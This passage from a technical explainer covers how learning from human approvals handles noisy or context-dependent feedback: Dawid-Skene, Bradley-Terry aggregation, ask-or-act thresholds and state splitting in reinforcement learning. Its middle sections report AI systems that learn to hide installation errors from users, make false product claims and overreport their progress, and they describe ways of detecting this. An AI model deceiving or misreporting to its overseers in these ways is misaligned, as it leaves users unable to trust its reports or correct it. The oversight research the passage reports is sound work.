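In a building where 70% of the doors are push doors, the overseer's 5% slip rate gives an approval rate of 68%. With ε set to 5%, the formula returns 70%, the true share of push doors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that values from 5% to 20% cover most real annotation, but at 20% the formula returns 80%. A developer who believes that "closed door" has a single right answer will treat all the minority answers as errors and set ε to 32%. The formula then returns 100%, which implies that the building has no pull doors.

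### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Raters differ in how often they err, and nobody may know the right answers against which to check them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, where several doctors had taken the same patient's history. Their algorithm estimates the right answers and each observer's error rates together. For yes-or-no answers it works like this:

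1. Guess the right answer for every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. For each rater, work out how often they say yes when the right answer is yes, and how often they say yes when it is no. Also work out the share π of items whose right answer is yes.
3. Use these rates to compute the probability that each item's right answer is yes.
4. Return to step 2, counting an item that is 80% likely to be a yes as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no. Stop when the numbers settle.

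Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If rater *j* gave answer $y_{ij}$ to item *i*, the probability that the right answer is yes is

$$q_i=\frac{\pi\prod_j P_j(y_{ij}\mid \text{yes})}{\pi\prod_j P_j(y_{ij}\mid \text{yes})+(1-\pi)\prod_j P_j(y_{ij}\mid \text{no})}$$

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which a noise model overturns a majority vote. Two of three annotators put an item in category 1. But only 20% of items belong there, those two annotators often mislabel category 2 items as category 1, and the third annotator is more accurate. Under the model, the probability that the item belongs in category 1 is 11%.

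*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that the procedure can settle on a poor solution, so the starting guess matters. *SkillAggregation* (2024) lists a version that starts each rater at a random accuracy between 50% and 100%, which steers the procedure away from the mirror-image solution where every rater is usually wrong.

The main assumption is that raters err independently once the right answer is fixed. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators looking for names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. Such shared errors look like agreement, so the algorithm's confidence is too high.

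Dawid-Skene works well for push and pull doors if several overseers judge each door and the log keeps the doors separate. It labels the push doors "approve" and the pull doors "refuse", and the robot lacks only a feature that would let it predict the labels of new doors. Dawid-Skene can go wrong when one overseer knows something that the others do not.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each judge the same 100 doors, half of them push doors. Ten of the push doors open onto a ward where people often stand right behind them. Only Cara knows this, and she treats those ten like pull doors. Otherwise all three approve 95% of the time at push doors and 5% at pull doors. Starting from majority votes, the first round of counting finds that Ana and Ben approve about 96% of the doors labelled "approve" and Cara about 79%. With enough data, the figures settle at 95% and 77%. At a ward door where Ana and Ben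 approve and Cara refuses, the odds in favour of "approve" are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.23}{0.95}\approx 87$$

The algorithm therefore assigns a 98.9% probability that the robot should push the door into whoever is behind it, and the best-informed overseer appears to be the least reliable.

Checking how well the model fits would not reveal the mistake. The three answers are independent once we know whether a door is push or pull, so the model reproduces the frequency of every combination of answers exactly. We could detect the mistake by asking Cara about the same door twice. The fitted model implies that she contradicts herself on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of repeats at push doors, but she does so on only 9.5%.

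Strictness also gets lost. Passonneau and Carpenter show that an annotator whose answers do not depend on the true category has no influence on the result. That is sensible for someone who clicks at random. It is less sensible for a supervisor who refuses every request because the building houses frail patients. (Researchers have also used Dawid-Skene to combine reports of an agent's own errors, which a later section covers.)

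### Noise that varies from case to case

Some cases are harder to judge than others, so a fixed error rate is often unrealistic. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models in which each item has its own difficulty. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and allows the error probability ρ(x) to be any function of the prompt and response *x*.

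A model this flexible can explain any set of single answers. If 51% of the answers at closed doors are approvals, the model can fit them by treating approval as right and setting ρ("closed door") to 49%. No approval rate would count as evidence that the state covers two kinds of door. The loss correction has a version for this case, but *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) makes clear that it requires each item's own error rates, which single answers do not reveal.

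Pan and colleagues avoid estimating ρ(x). Their method measures how similar the texts of two samples are, then trains on a fraction of the data chosen by the developer, leaving out samples whose labels contradict those of similar samples. It beat earlier noise-handling methods on several benchmarks. Whether it discards real information depends on the measure of similarity. If 90 of 100 similar cases are approvals and the developer keeps 90% of the data, the method will tend to drop the ten refusals. If the texts do reflect the difference between the cases, say because the dangerous requests mention a crowded ward, the refusals will be most similar to other refusals, and the method will keep them. The method is therefore better suited to context that a model has in its input but does not use than to context that nobody recorded.

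### How comparison training combines hidden contexts

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what a single set of scores represents when people's choices depend on a hidden context *z*. In their model, option *a* has utility *u(a, z)*, and a person in context *z* picks the option with the higher utility. Let *p(a, b)* be the share of all comparisons between *a* and *b* that *a* wins. The Borda count of an option is its average share of wins:

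$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of options, and an option counts as winning half the time against itself. Borda count is named after a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Bradley-Terry training ranks options by Borda count when data is unlimited and every pair is compared equally often (Theorem 3.1 of their paper).

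The reason lies in the condition for the best fit. Apart from a small term that keeps the scores from growing too large, the fitted scores $\hat u$ must satisfy, for every option *a*,

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

where σ is the Bradley-Terry probability. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for *a*, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so options with more total wins must have higher scores. Nothing else about the choices affects the order.

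With two options, this comes down to a majority vote. In the Pell Grant example from the first section, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that perhaps 80% of the chatbot's users come from high-income families. Suppose each of those users loses 1 unit of utility in wasted attention by reading about the grant, and each low-income user gains 20. Mentioning it is then worth an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so training scores the answer without the grant 1.39 points higher and treats the other 20% of choices as noise. The recorded choices would not change even if each low-income user gained 200 units instead of 20.

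If people's own choices have some Bradley-Terry randomness, the strength of their preferences affects the data, but only slightly. High-income users, who prefer the other content by 1 point, would still pick the grant answer 27% of the time. If low-income users' preference for the grant answer grows from 3 points to 20, the average utility of mentioning the grant rises from −0.2 to 3.2, but the share of all comparisons that the grant answer wins rises only from 40.6% to 41.5%. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows more generally that, under a standard statistical model of this kind, training recovers a weighted average of people's utilities that gives less weight to those with strong preferences.

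Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this discounting is always bad. They warn that a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

With three or more options, training may not even follow the majority. The following table restates an example from their proofs, with the hidden context as three groups of people:

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
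|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average utility** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote and has more than twice B's average utility. But B beats C with 90%, which gives B the highest Borda count, so training favors B.

The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when no set of scores fits the choices exactly, training finds the closest fit, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the table's example, A overtakes B once the developer compares A with B more than 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, even though no one's preferences have changed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a similar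 example in which five people rank colours. Three of them put blue first, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6 because those three all rank red above green. Without green, blue would win three votes to two.

### When hidden variation does no harm

Theorem 3.2 gives conditions under which comparison training does rank options by average utility. Hidden context shifts each option's utility above or below its average. The ranking is correct if these shifts are independent across options and all have the same distribution, and that distribution satisfies a mild technical condition. Momentary errors of judgement can fit this description, since a tired person may misjudge any of the options in either direction.

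Differences in taste usually don't fit. A rater who likes long answers raises the utility of all of them together, so the amounts added to their utilities are not independent. The door type doesn't fit either, because it changes the value of opening the door but not the value of waiting for help. Suppose opening is worth 1 at a push door and −20 at a pull door, where the robot damages the frame, and waiting is worth 0. If 70% of the doors are push doors, the average value of opening is −5.3, yet a consistent overseer would prefer opening in 70% of comparisons, so training would rank opening first.

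Theorem 3.4 shows that, in general, a better algorithm cannot solve this problem with the same data. The proof needs only two options. For example, waiting might always be worth 0 in two buildings, while the value of opening a door varies. In the first building, opening is worth 3 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 1. In the second, it is worth 1 half the time and −3 the other half, an average of −1. The overseer prefers opening exactly half the time in both buildings, so an algorithm that sees only comparisons must rank the two actions the same way in both and gets at least one building wrong. Asking people to report their utilities would avoid this problem, because scores fitted to those reports by least squares would converge to the averages.

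The theorem assumes that people always pick the option they value more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, allow for Bradley-Terry randomness in each person's choices and ask how much average utility is lost. They scale utilities from 0 to 1, so that someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one with probability σ(β). At β = 5 that is 99.3%. If each user makes one comparison, then for every method there is some population for which the best achievable average utility is at least

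$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

times what the method delivers. At β = 5 the ratio is about 2.5. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, matches this limit. Standard reward-model training does worse, with a ratio that can grow exponentially in β under the usual rule that the trained model must stay close to its starting point. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

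Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured an effect on real language models, using Anthropic's dataset, in which some comparisons record which response is more helpful and others which is more harmless. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the dataset so that the prompt would not reveal which criterion applied. They tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of the pairs. A model trained on both kinds of label, with nothing to distinguish the two, did so in 25.1%. A later section covers r², a measure the paper proposes for detecting such mixtures.

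### The price of each mistake

Whether a learner should treat refusals as noise depends on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose an overseer approves 90% of a robot's requests to open a certain kind of door. Opening a door gains 1 point if it is safe and loses 20 if it is not, because someone gets hurt. Asking first subtracts 0.3 for the overseer's time. The refusals may all be mistakes, in which case every door was safe, or they may reflect a hidden danger at 10% of the doors.

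| | Refusals are slips | Refusals track a hidden danger |
|---|---|---|
| Open without asking | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 |
| Ask every time | 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

Asking is worth the same in both columns because the overseer refuses 10% of requests either way, and a refused door earns nothing.

Let *h* be the probability that the danger is real. Opening without asking is then worth (1 − *h*) × 1 + *h* × (−1.1) = 1 − 2.1*h*. This falls below 0.6, the value of asking, when *h* exceeds 0.4/2.1, or about 19%. The robot should therefore ask even if it thinks slips are four times as likely as a hidden danger. The threshold is low because ignoring a real danger loses 1.7 per door compared with asking, while asking needlessly loses only 0.4. The same threshold applies if only some refusals are slips, so the robot should ask if more than 19% of the refusals mark a real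 danger.

In general, for an approval rate *a*, a gain *g* from an acceptable action, a loss *L* from an unacceptable one and a cost *c* of asking, the robot should ask when

$$h>\frac{(1-a)g+c}{(1-a)(g+L)}$$

If the loss from an injury were 100 instead of 20, the threshold would be 4%, and if it were 5, the threshold would be 67%. If the approval rate were 99% and the other figures stayed the same, asking would never be worthwhile, because even if the danger were real, the average loss would be too small to justify asking at every door. The calculation assumes that the overseer never approves a dangerous door. If they approved 5% of dangerous doors, the original threshold would rise only to about 20%.

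None of the noise models above supplies *h*. With ε at 10%, the corrected loss turns the 90% approval rate into 100%, so the robot opens every door, as if *h* were 0. With no correction, the model predicts approval 90% of the time. If the robot takes this as the chance that opening is acceptable, it values opening at −1.1 and asks every time, as if *h* were 1. The developer's choice of loss function therefore determines whether the robot opens the door or asks, without anyone considering how likely the danger is or how bad it would be.

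Finding out whether the refusals were slips would usually be worthwhile. Suppose *h* is 19% and the robot has 1,000 such doors ahead of it. Either policy earns about 600. A robot that knew the truth would earn 1,000 if the refusals were slips and 600 otherwise, or about 924 on average. Knowing the truth is therefore worth up to 324, which is more than the value of the overseer's time for 1,000 questions. Asking the overseer again about a few dozen of the refused cases would do much to settle the question. A robot that has already stopped asking no longer receives the refusals that could show its mistake.

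### The price of seeing context in everything

A learner also does worse if it treats every refusal as if it might have a hidden reason. If the refusals in the example are slips, asking every time loses 0.4 per door, with 0.3 lost to the question and 0.1 to safe doors that the robot leaves shut because the overseer slipped. More questions may also tire the overseer and cause more slips.

A learner that searches for a missing feature can find a false one by chance. Suppose the log contains five refusals, all of them slips, and the robot has 50 unused on-or-off readings, each unrelated to the doors and on half the time. A given reading has the same value at all five refusals with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, so about three of the 50 will match by chance. One might be whether the corridor lights were on. If the robot takes this for the reason, it will ask needlessly at half of all doors. If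 there is a real danger unrelated to the lights, the result is worse, because the robot will open the other half without asking, and a tenth of those doors will be dangerous. With ten refusals, the expected number of such coincidences falls to about 0.1.

Each added feature also leaves less data per state. Five on-or-off features split one state into 32, so 100 records leave about three for each. At a 10% slip rate, a state with three records contains at least one mistaken refusal 27% of the time, so about nine of the 32 states will look risky because of slips alone.

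A large reward model can make this mistake without any deliberate search. It reads the whole conversation, so there is nearly always some detail of wording that sets a mistaken label apart from the correct ones. Pan and colleagues write the expected training loss at a case *x* as

$$(1-\rho(x))\,\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}+\rho(x)\,\mathcal L_{\text{noise}}$$

where the two terms are the losses against the right answer and against wrong ones. Lowering the total rewards the model for predicting the errors as well, and Pan and colleagues warn that reward models tend to memorise them. Later reinforcement learning can then amplify the memorised errors, as the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly.

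## When the overseer is the one who lacks information

The overseer can also know less than the learner. In the first section, an assistant that installs software suppressed an error message, and the user approved a failed installation. If the user rejects failures they can see and approves hidden ones, the assistant's records will contain contradictory feedback about the same outcome.

Approval prompts often show people only part of what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looks at 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on people's files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the script contains.

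### Judging by a belief about what happened

Lang and colleagues model an overseer in this position. Let $s$ be the full history of what the system did, $O(s)$ the part that the overseer sees, and $G(s)$ the value the overseer would place on the history if they knew all of it. The overseer instead forms a belief $B(s'\mid O(s))$, which gives a probability to each history $s'$ that might lie behind the view, and judges by the average:

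$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

The overseer's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with these averages as scores. Training that assumes the overseer saw everything therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, and favours whatever looks best to the overseer.

In the paper's main example, the assistant installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point because the user dislikes it. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped there (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5), so the user's estimate of the log's value is the average, −2.

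| After installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Logging errors is best, but training on this user's feedback produces an assistant that suppresses them. A sufficiently suspicious user would prevent this. If the user assigns probability *h* to a hidden failure, the short log seems to be worth 1 − 6*h*, which is higher than the −4 of a visible failure when *h* is below 5/6. Lang and colleagues trained systems on feedback from simulated users and found that the behaviour switched at the threshold given by this formula.

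A user's suspicion can also make training favor the wrong action, though. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the user is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure. Stopping after the drivers is the best choice, with a true value of 1, but to the user it appears to be worth −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging has a true value of −2.5, and the user values it correctly. Training therefore produces an assistant that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the user can then see from the log that the assistant hid nothing.

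### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each history. The overestimation error is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls below $G$. Each is zero otherwise. For a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, $\bar E^+$ is the average overestimation error, $\bar E^-$ is the average underestimation error, $J$ is the average true value, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the average apparent value.

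Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher overestimation error $\bar E^+$ and a higher apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$. It shows **overjustification** if it has a lower underestimation error $\bar E^-$ and a lower true value $J$. Neither definition requires intent. Suppressing errors is deceptive inflation relative to logging them, since it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5. The doomed CUDA attempt is overjustification relative to stopping, since it lowers the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 and the true value from 1 to −2.5.

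Their main theorem says when training must produce at least one of the two. It assumes that the same history always gives the overseer the same view. Take a policy that is truly best but does not look best, and one that looks best but is not truly best. The second must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to the first. The proof rests on one identity:

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^+-\bar E^-$$

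Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side of the equation rises. The right side must rise equally, which can happen only if $\bar E^+$ rises (deceptive inflation) or $\bar E^-$ falls (overjustification).

### What feedback reveals when the belief is known

A developer who knows what the overseer saw and believed can try to infer $G$, and sometimes this works perfectly. In a second example from the same paper, the assistant earns a reward of 1 for installing Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library, for another 5. A failed attempt subtracts 1 and always appears in the log, but success leaves no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which the user dislikes. If the log mentions only Python, the assistant may have installed NumPy without detailed logging or never tried.

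Suppose the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the log came from a quiet installation. The user would then value the log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. Skipping NumPy always produces this log, so standard training favours skipping, even though its true value is 1. Trying to install NumPy with ordinary logging is worth 3 if it succeeds half the time.

A learner that knows about the 90% can correct for it. Doing nothing is worth 0, a failed NumPy attempt without Python is worth −1, and a failed attempt after installing Python is worth 0. None of these logs is ambiguous. The last two differ only in whether Python was installed, so Python must be worth 1 on its own. The learner can then solve 0.9*x* + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 and find that Python with NumPy is worth 6.

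The same correction fails in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the user's feedback depends only on an average of the rewards for the two cases. If the user thinks both cases are equally likely, the true rewards of 10 and 10 fit the feedback, but so do −90 for success with logging and 110 for success with errors suppressed. A learner that inferred the second pair would suppress errors every time, even if it had a perfect model of the user's belief.

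In general, the beliefs form a matrix $\mathbf B$ with one row for each view and one column for each history. Unlimited comparisons determine $\mathbf B G$ up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best. Adding $G'$ to the true values $G$ leaves the feedback unchanged if $\mathbf B G'=0$. Lang and colleagues also assume that the value of a history is the sum of rewards for the states it passes through, so $G'$ must be such a sum too. Feedback determines $G$ up to the constant exactly when the only $G'$ that meets both conditions is zero. In that case, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

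Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four settings of these two examples, with simulated users whose beliefs the learner knew. Standard training chose a suboptimal policy in all four, and training with the belief model found the best policy in three. In one of those three, a CUDA case, the feedback still left the values ambiguous, and they attributed that success to luck.

### Modelling beliefs about features

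In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an overseer's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability, because nobody forms probabilities over every possible history of a complex task. The overseer's score is the sum of the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they care about it.

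Suppose a reviewer gives valid code 2 points and subtracts 5 for a vulnerability. They review two programs that are both valid and both vulnerable, but they notice the vulnerability in only one, so they score that program −3 and the other 2. A learner that uses only the programs' contents has two conflicting scores for the same features. If it has learned from other programs that validity is worth 2 points, it will average the scores to −0.5 and estimate the vulnerability penalty at 2.5 points, half the true figure. If the learner is also told which vulnerability the reviewer missed, the scores no longer conflict, and the difference between them gives the correct penalty of 5.

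If the reviewer had missed both vulnerabilities, nothing in the scores would show how much the reviewer minds them, and a learner could even conclude that the reviewer likes them. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the overseer's values if adding and scaling the feature combinations the overseer believes they saw can produce every combination that can really occur. This condition requires the overseer to notice each kind of flaw sometimes, but not every time.

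For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest training the reward model only on what the overseer saw. A language model reads the overseer's view, and a simple scoring layer on its internal representation learns to predict the feedback. The language model then reads the full record, and the same layer scores it. Approval of a short log therefore rewards what the log seemed to show rather than the failures it hid. If the overseer saw everything but misunderstood it, the language model's representation of their view has to reflect that misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version. They describe this step as the most speculative part of their proposal, which they have not tested.

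Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, doubt that belief models will carry over to open-ended tasks, because someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand. This objection applies less to a language model that supplies its own features. Their alternative trains a second model, the monitor, to look for deception in the full record, and leaves the overseer's view unchanged. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claims and penalises the agent for those it confirms. In the CUDA example, suppressing errors looks 1 point better on average, and half of all attempts fail. If the monitor caught every hidden failure, a penalty of more than 2 points for each would remove the advantage. If it caught half, the penalty would have to exceed 4 points. In experiments with small language models, the method beat the strongest alternative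 by 26% at reducing deception in role-play tasks, and it still helped when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

### Why repeat ratings give the wrong diagnosis

These methods help only a developer who already suspects that the overseer lacked information, and repeat ratings give no reason to suspect this. Suppose half of an assistant's failed installations leave an error on the screen. The user approves 5% of those and 95% of the others, so "failed installation" has a 50% approval rate. The user gives different answers 9.5% of the time when rating the same screen twice, and a second user who follows the same rule disagrees with the first equally often. Overseers who approve only push doors produce the same figures, so asking more people does not help either.

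The repeat ratings show that the answers have a stable cause, but that cause is what was on the screen. As described in the first section, a learner that splits the state by whether an error was shown can gain approval by hiding errors. Hiding them here would raise the approval rate on failed installations from 50% to 95%.

Excluding every feature of the display from the state would go too far, because people care about some of them. The user in the NumPy example does dislike long logs. The developer needs to know whether the display would still affect the answer if the overseer knew what had happened.

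### The fuller-record check

The developer can test whether an overseer lacked information by showing them a fuller record of the same case and seeing whether their answer changes. Some answers will change through slips alone, so the developer should also show randomly chosen cases again with the original view. The table gives the share of answers that change. In every row but the first, overseers make a mistake 5% of the time.

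| Explanation | Original view again | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50% | 50% |
| The learner does not record the type of door | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| The overseer could not see some errors | 9.5% | 90.5% where the error was hidden, 9.5% where it was visible |

The door overseer's answers stay the same because they had already seen the handle, so the robot's sensor readings add nothing new. In the last row, the fuller record changes 50% of answers overall if half the errors were hidden. The developer can distinguish this from coin tossing by comparing the overall rate with the first column. Nearly all the changes at hidden errors also go from approval to refusal, whereas a coin-tosser changes equally often in both directions.

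If overseers' answers change when they see the fuller record, the developer should train on the new answers and show overseers the fuller record in future. If the answers stay the same, the developer can look for a missing feature. A preference about the display, such as a dislike of long logs, is safe to learn if overseers still hold it after seeing the fuller record.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, ran something close to this check with 200 people who used a shopping chatbot. Participants chose whether to buy an item, rated the chatbot, and rated it again after buyers had learned whether the item met their requirements. One version of the chatbot had learned from ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation. Participants' average rating of this version fell from 3.74 out of 5 to 2.65. Another version had learned from ratings given after a simulated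 outcome, and its average barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, so being asked twice did not by itself lower the ratings. The first version had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had the 8K resolution the customer needed, but it would have seemed slightly better than the second if judged only by the initial ratings.

A fuller record does not guarantee a better-informed answer, however. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 people approve or refuse an agent's requests, some of which broke the user's instructions in ways that only earlier steps revealed. In one case, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the file it asked to send contained the raw invoices. Each participant used one of four displays, three of which appear here:

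| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| User's instructions and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated just above the decision buttons | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People with the full log still approved about a third of the unsafe requests, so an overseer who approves a request after seeing the full log may only have missed the relevant line. Stating the combined effect may help, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. A developer can also ask the overseer what they think the action will do, and set aside answers based on a misreading.

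Approval of legitimate requests was also slightly lower with the fuller displays. If the cause is greater caution rather than chance, some approvals will turn into refusals even when the record contains nothing bad. The check should therefore include harmless cases to measure how often this happens.

The record must not depend on the agent's own account. *DecepEval* (2026) describes a coding agent that knew a defect remained but reported more progress than its files showed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that telling agents to report problems truthfully made misleading reports much rarer but did not eliminate them. Automatic logs can be wrong too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records of agents handling airline bookings and found that 68% listed actions by the grading software as the agent's own. In 58 records, the agent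 had done nothing, yet the log showed the complete correct sequence of actions. An overseer who relied on one of those logs would approve work the agent never did, and would do so again each time they repeated the review.

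## Tests for splitting a state in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, faced the problem of look-alike cases long before chatbots were trained on approvals. A robot that senses only the walls beside it may find that moving north from one kind of corridor sometimes leads quickly to the goal and sometimes does not. The world may be random, or the robot may be recording two different corridors as one state. No overseer is involved, but the robot has the same choice as a learner with contradictory approvals. It can average the results or split the state.

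*Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1994) describes an early solution, Whitehead's Lion algorithm, which gives a state with inconsistent rewards such a low value that the robot never returns to it. This works only if the world has no randomness and some route to the goal avoids every such state. A delivery robot that followed this rule would avoid all closed doors.

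Later methods test whether history improves prediction. A state representation is Markovian if the current state and action predict the next state and reward as well as the whole history would. When two corridors share a label, where the robot came from may reveal which one it is in, so history can improve the prediction. If the test finds an improvement, the state is split into several.

### Splitting to predict observations

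Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, gave the robot a probabilistic model of the world, which it learns from experience. The model has hidden states, and the robot keeps a probability $b_i$ of being in each state $i$. After it takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the new probability of state $j$ is

$$b'_j \propto O(o\mid j)\sum_i T(j\mid i,a)\,b_i$$

where $T$ is the probability that the action leads from $i$ to $j$, and $O$ is the probability of observing $o$ in $j$. Bowyer (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, describes how the robot learns these probabilities and decides when it needs another state:

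1. The robot acts for a while and records its actions and observations.
2. It counts transitions in fractions, because it never sees the hidden states. If it was 80% likely to be in state $i$ before an action and 50% likely to be in state $j$ afterwards, it adds 0.4 to the count for that transition. It converts the totals into new probabilities and repeats the step until they barely change.
3. It compares two batches of experience, gathered under somewhat different conditions. For each state, it tallies where each action led and what it observed.
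4. If a chi-squared test finds a difference between the batches at the 5% level, the robot splits the state in two and learns the whole model again.

Suppose the delivery robot pushes 40 closed doors in one wing and opens 30, then pushes 40 in another wing and opens 18. If every closed door had the same chance of opening, a gap this large would be rare. The chi-squared statistic is 7.5, above the 5% cutoff of 3.84, so the robot would split the state "closed door". The test would probably have found no difference between the wings if both had the same mix of push and pull doors.

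In a simulated task where a spacecraft travels between two space stations and docks, Chrisman's system learned the best policy but created many more states than the task needed, which Bowyer calls oversplitting. The test responds to any difference in what the robot observes, including the colour of a block when colour has no effect on the task. Repeated testing may add to the oversplitting. A model with 10 states and 4 actions needs 40 tests of transitions and 10 of observations, so testing at the 5% level would produce about 2.5 false alarms per round even if no state needed splitting.

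### Splitting to predict reward

Chrisman asked whether a learner could make only the distinctions that affect reward, and conjectured that it could not. McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, presented an algorithm that does. It keeps Chrisman's kind of model but splits a state only when the split helps predict the return (the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less).

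Variable returns alone do not justify a split. If a corridor leads to a prize that appears at random half the time, returns vary widely, but remembering the route into the corridor does not help predict them. McCallum's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, explains how the algorithm separates this case from a hidden difference. The robot groups its returns by the state it came from and by the action it took next. For each group of $n$ returns with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, it calculates a confidence interval:

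$$\bar x \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $t$ comes from Student's t distribution and sets the confidence level. If two intervals for the same action do not overlap, the robot makes a copy of the state for each cluster of overlapping intervals and assigns each incoming route to the matching copy. Suppose the robot records 25 returns after arriving from the east, with a mean of 5, and 25 after arriving from the west, with a mean of 3. Both groups have a standard deviation of 2. The 95% intervals run from about 4.2 to 5.8 and from 2.2 to 3.8, so the robot splits the state. With a random prize, the two groups would usually have similar means and overlapping intervals, however much the individual returns varied.

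McCallum tested the algorithm in a maze shaped like the letter M, where the robot senses only whether there is a wall on each of its four sides. Three corridor squares look identical, but the robot should go south in the middle one and north in the outer two. The algorithm first detected that returns from the "corridor" state differed according to whether the robot had come from the middle of the top row. After a few more rounds of splitting and merging, it had one state for the middle corridor and a single state for the outer two, because the same action was right in both.

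However, a difference in value can matter even when the best action is the same. McCallum proves this with a small maze, which can be simplified as follows. Suppose a robot can go to either of two junctions and should turn right at both. The first junction is worth 10 points, with a 2-point penalty for reaching it, and the second is worth 3 points, with a 1-point penalty. If the robot records both junctions as one state, the two routes appear to lead to the same place, so it takes the route with the smaller penalty and ends up at the worse junction. McCallum's rule is therefore to separate states that differ in either their best action or their value.

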